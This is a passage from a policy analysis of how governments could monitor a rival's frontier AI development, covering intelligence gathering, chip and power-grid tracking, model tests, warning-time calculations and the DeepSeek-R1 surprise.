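Intelligence agencies can look for signs of capability that no test would show, such as which researchers a project hires, what its laboratories stop publishing and how much of their work they give to AI. Inspectors can also interview staff or protect whistleblowers if the two governments agree to it. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, of which three are technical and the others are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. These last three need no new technology, so states could start using them before any trusted hardware exists.

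Internal use is probably the most informative of these signs. A laboratory that gives most of its research to an unreleased model has shown that it trusts the model with difficult work, and an informant could report this without understanding how the model was made. The Axios report on internal models is a small example of employees disclosing something that no public benchmark could have shown. But "far more powerful" is hard to quantify, and the employees might be mistaken about how their models compare with a competitor's.

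Publications have become harder to interpret. A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a promising method may have found that it works. But when leading laboratories routinely keep their methods secret, an analyst learns little from their silence.

Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well any of the three methods works. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Governments also have trouble using secret intelligence to convince others, because showing the evidence could expose the source. These methods are hardest to use against small projects staffed by carefully chosen people, which better algorithms make possible.

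### How much error to accept

Each method will miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones. Technical work can reduce these errors, but it can't determine how many a government should tolerate. Daley draws this lesson from the talks on a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections also gave the visiting side a chance to spy.

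A made-up example shows why seismology could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose instruments left 50 tremors a year unexplained, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would find at least one test 28% of the time, and seven would find one 55% of the time. Inspectors who went to the most suspicious sites would do better. But no calculation could show whether a 28% risk of being caught would deter the Soviet Union, or whether raising the risk to 55% was worth four more visits by foreign inspectors.

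The two governments never agreed on a number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, where inspections would have been needed most. A state could cheat by setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of the digging and the consequences of being caught. As in the dispute over inspections, both sides used real technical facts, but those facts did not determine either side's standard.

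Tests of AI models involve the same choice. Suppose a country declares 100 models a year, two of them dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it would raise 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones a year. Inspectors could make the test less sensitive, so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless models but caught just 60% of dangerous ones. It would then raise about one false alarm a year but miss at least one dangerous model in most years. A government that mainly fears a surprise would prefer the more sensitive test, while one that might respond to an alarm with sabotage has good reason to prefer the test with fewer false alarms.

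Even close cooperation doesn't remove the need for judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If evaluators with extensive private data can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, two rival states with less access will probably disagree about it too.

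### Using chip counts and tests together

A state needs its rival's consent to test an unreleased model, but not to photograph a data center. Harack similarly argues that satellites and spies can reveal the broad outlines of a country's investment in computing but are of limited use for learning what the computers are doing. A sensible monitoring scheme would use information about hardware to decide where to look, then test the models found there.

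Daley analyzes one such scheme, in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical body would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if something didn't match. The agreement would provide warning but not cap what either side could build. Daley thinks it could appeal to both governments only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent.

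Inspectors have to match records to chips very precisely. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, performs about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can't account for 5% of that, the missing compute is enough for a training run of nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times what DeepSeek-V3 took. As algorithms improve, the same 5% could train a more dangerous model each year.

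Tests would help inspectors keep up with that change. Suppose a declared model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does as well on the agreed tests as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier. The inspectors would then know that the methods used in declared projects have become about ten times as efficient. If they suspect that a hidden cluster has performed 10²³ FLOP, they should treat it as they would have treated 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. This correction would still be too small if the hidden project had better methods than the declared ones.

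The combination also gives each state more to lose. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its hardware is and how quickly its government could mobilize computing power in a crisis. Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, the missing data makes its rival more suspicious, and the rival demands more intrusive inspections. AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same records, including records a state handed over years earlier.

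Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Early research has reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but it is far from showing that the approach would work against a hostile government. Daley also suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies start testing monitoring systems before any treaty exists, perhaps in separate national exercises. Scientists did this before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, developing methods that its verification system later used, but the work took two decades.

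## Whether warning from hardware would come in time

The United States and China have no monitoring agreement of this kind, so a government that fears a rival's breakthrough depends mostly on its own ability to detect it early enough. Warning time is the interval between the first observable sign of a dangerous project and the last moment when a response could still stop it. In that interval, analysts have to notice the sign, work out what it means and convince their leaders, who then have to act.

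### How much warning hardware gives

A data center is usually easiest to spot while it is being built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would probably reveal a large underwater site during construction or maintenance, but that finding one already running would be much harder.

Better algorithms shorten the warning because a rival may be able to train a dangerous model on chips it already has. Suppose the model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the rival has 10,000 H100s. At half the chips' peak 8-bit speed, training would take about 117 days. A government that learned of the run on its first day would have nearly four months to respond. If the rival found methods that cut the compute needed tenfold, the government would have about 12 days.

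Better algorithms also let a hidden project use a smaller site. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 20,000 H100s to finish in two years. They would draw 32 megawatts with cooling, and satellites can readily find sites above about 10 megawatts. But if the compute requirement fell tenfold each year, a project with the same goal could stay below 10 megawatts by starting six months later. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the project would have to start 13 months later.

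Parshall chose two years because a longer run wouldn't be worth starting. Someone who waited could begin later with better methods and still finish first. The longest run worth starting is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall assumes that under a strict treaty these would grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which makes T about two years. If algorithms improved 3× a year instead and nothing else changed, T would drop to about ten months. At 10×, it would be five months. Inspectors who planned on having two years to find a site could be far too slow.

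Parshall's main result is more encouraging. Even a cluster of 16 H100s, far too small for satellites to find, draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. It also runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used grid data to find cannabis farms that were each stealing roughly as much power as such a cluster uses, and cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

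A cluster would be harder to notice inside a factory that uses at least five times as much power as the cluster, and inspectors would have to visit. The method also needs data from the power company. A government can get that data at home, or abroad under a treaty, but a rival government is unlikely to volunteer it.

### The cost of old information about algorithms

A government might have an up-to-date count of a rival's chips but old information about the rival's methods. If that information is s years old and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the government will underestimate effective compute by a factor of about

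(C × A now) / (C × A as of s years ago) = a^s

The table illustrates how quickly this error grows.

| Age of the information | Error at 3× a year | Error at 10× a year | Error at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× | 7.7× |
| 1 year | 3× | 10× | 60× |
| 2 years | 9× | 100× | 3,600× |

Epoch AI expects most of its estimates of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, an estimate of it that isn't updated will be off by that much in less than two months, and by a factor of ten after a year. On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

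These figures are close to a worst case. A monitor can read published research, so old information matters only for methods the rival has kept secret. The value of a should then be the yearly growth of the rival's private advantage, which is probably much smaller than the rates in the table. Mertens and colleagues estimated the size of such advantages but not how fast they grow.

A monitor can also correct for a delay of s years by multiplying the estimate by a^s, but it has to guess a, the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Anson Ho's interval for this factor is 2× to 50×. If a monitor with year-old information assumed 10×, the corrected estimate could still be five times too high or too low.

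### The DeepSeek-R1 surprise

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. On January 27, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said the model had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. The article infers that American intelligence agencies had not given a proper warning, though it acknowledges that much of their work is classified.

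Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior American officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, within the range OpenAI had estimated. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to match it (The Washington Times, 2025).

There had been signs that DeepSeek was a serious competitor. Chinese media had profiled the company and its ambitions since 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024. In December, DeepSeek published the number of chips and hours it had used to train V3, R1's predecessor. The Hoover Institution later studied the researchers behind the company's five public papers and found that more than half had never left China to study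 or work, so an analyst who looked only at Chinese researchers returning from American laboratories would have missed most of them.

Such signs are much easier to spot afterward. The Cipher Brief's list includes DeepSeek's 1,950-square-meter office, which would hardly have set it apart from other Chinese technology companies. None of the signs would have shown that DeepSeek could match o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Monitoring hardware would not have helped much either, since the cluster that trained V3 drew only about 2.5 megawatts, not counting cooling.

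Officials were still arguing about DeepSeek's resources months later. In June 2025, a senior American official said the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. The Japan Times (2025) reported a growing belief in Washington that DeepSeek's capabilities might have been exaggerated and had relied heavily on American technology. If DeepSeek had many more chips than it disclosed, a more accurate count of them would have given some warning. But by June anyone could download R1 and test it, so the uncertainty was mainly about how DeepSeek had built it.

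R1 is also a case of catching up. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning training worked, and officials knew what a successful copy would be able to do. They would have less information if a rival made the first breakthrough in secret.

### What a monitor should watch

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) presents R1 as evidence of a wider weakness in plans to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage. Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, and that governments should also track a "second big three" of new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient ways to learn from data. Arnold adds that progress may be scattered across many laboratories and come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that a state might spread false information to make its program look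 weaker.

The Transformer supports part of this argument. Inventing it took only eight chips, so satellites could not have detected the work. But its advantage grew with the size of the training run, so anyone using it to take the lead would have needed far more hardware. If the next major advance is similar, a monitor will probably miss the discovery. It could still see a small developer buying the chips to exploit it, but a leading developer would already have them.

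Arnold's longer list would also be hard to monitor in full, because a government can't photograph a secret architecture. For the second big three, it would have to rely mainly on informants and tests of released models.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are more optimistic about the time available, writing that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". They also note that leading projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily.

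A timescale of months to years is consistent with the simple model of software-only acceleration, in which ten doublings of efficiency took from about five months to more than four years. Progress would be slower still if it required near-frontier experiments.

But Hendrycks and Khoja estimate how long the process would take, and warning time starts only when a rival notices it. A developer could begin by reassigning chips in buildings that had been on satellite images for years, so a rival who knew where the data centers were might still learn too late what was happening inside. In the faster case, with the returns parameter r at 1.3, a rival who took three months to notice would find that efficiency had already risen 16-fold, and the next 64-fold gain would take only about two more months.

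David Abecassis argued in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a red line at automated research is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps without ever clearly crossing the line. A foreign government has to judge this from a distance, when even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and post-training can improve a model after evaluators have tested it.

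METR's later work at Anthropic supports the point about small steps. Even with access to internal data and staff, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign government without that access would find it even harder to tell exactly when a developer had crossed a threshold.

Abecassis therefore proposes red lines at earlier stages that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. This would give more warning, since few companies can make the chips and a large data center takes time to build. Abecassis acknowledges that it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

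Drawing the line earlier would not help with chips that have already left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but the paper concludes that nobody can completely rule it out. Such a site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

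How well Abecassis's line would work depends on whether the important algorithmic gains require large runs. If they appear only in runs too large for hidden chips, limiting new hardware also keeps those gains from whoever holds the chips. If they work at any scale, the hidden chips could become more dangerous every year even if no one buys more.

Delaney's view in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is closer to that of Hendrycks and Khoja. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, but Delaney would find that surprising because progress has been fairly steady. However, progress that is steady on average can still include large jumps, such as the one that came with the first reasoning models.

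*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), treats the amount of computing and research needed for key capabilities as an open question. Until researchers answer it, a government can't know how much warning time it has left, even if it spots the first sign immediately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Analysts could then lose much of the warning time trying to persuade them.

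### When a chip build-up is only a chip build-up

A government can also raise a false alarm. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. They might then activate plans for sabotage. Arnold worries that fear of missing a real breakthrough would push governments to act on weak evidence.

The location and owners of an underwater computing center off Hainan, in southern China, could look suspicious, but they don't show that anyone is training a dangerous model there. Several of the companies behind it are under American sanctions, and the intelligence firm Strider says key participants have ties to the Chinese military. Yet Strider and its research partner found that the site was supporting DeepSeek-based AI assistants that could handle about 7,000 conversations a second, according to The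 Washington Times. The site could also have other uses.

Correcting for old information about algorithms makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a government normally investigates any Chinese site with more than 800,000 H100-equivalents. It would ignore Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000, and the VNET site at Bayin Ulanqab, with 123,000. If its information is a year old and it assumes progress of 10× a year, it should lower the threshold to 80,000, and both sites would then exceed it even if neither had changed. If it keeps the original threshold, it risks missing a project whose secret methods are ten times better.

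Power data could help rule out some of these sites. Parshall reports that training and inference draw power in different patterns, and that the difference is detectable even upstream of a site's own meter. But reinforcement learning can look like serving a model to customers, so a monitor who dismissed every site with an inference pattern could miss one where a developer was improving its best model.
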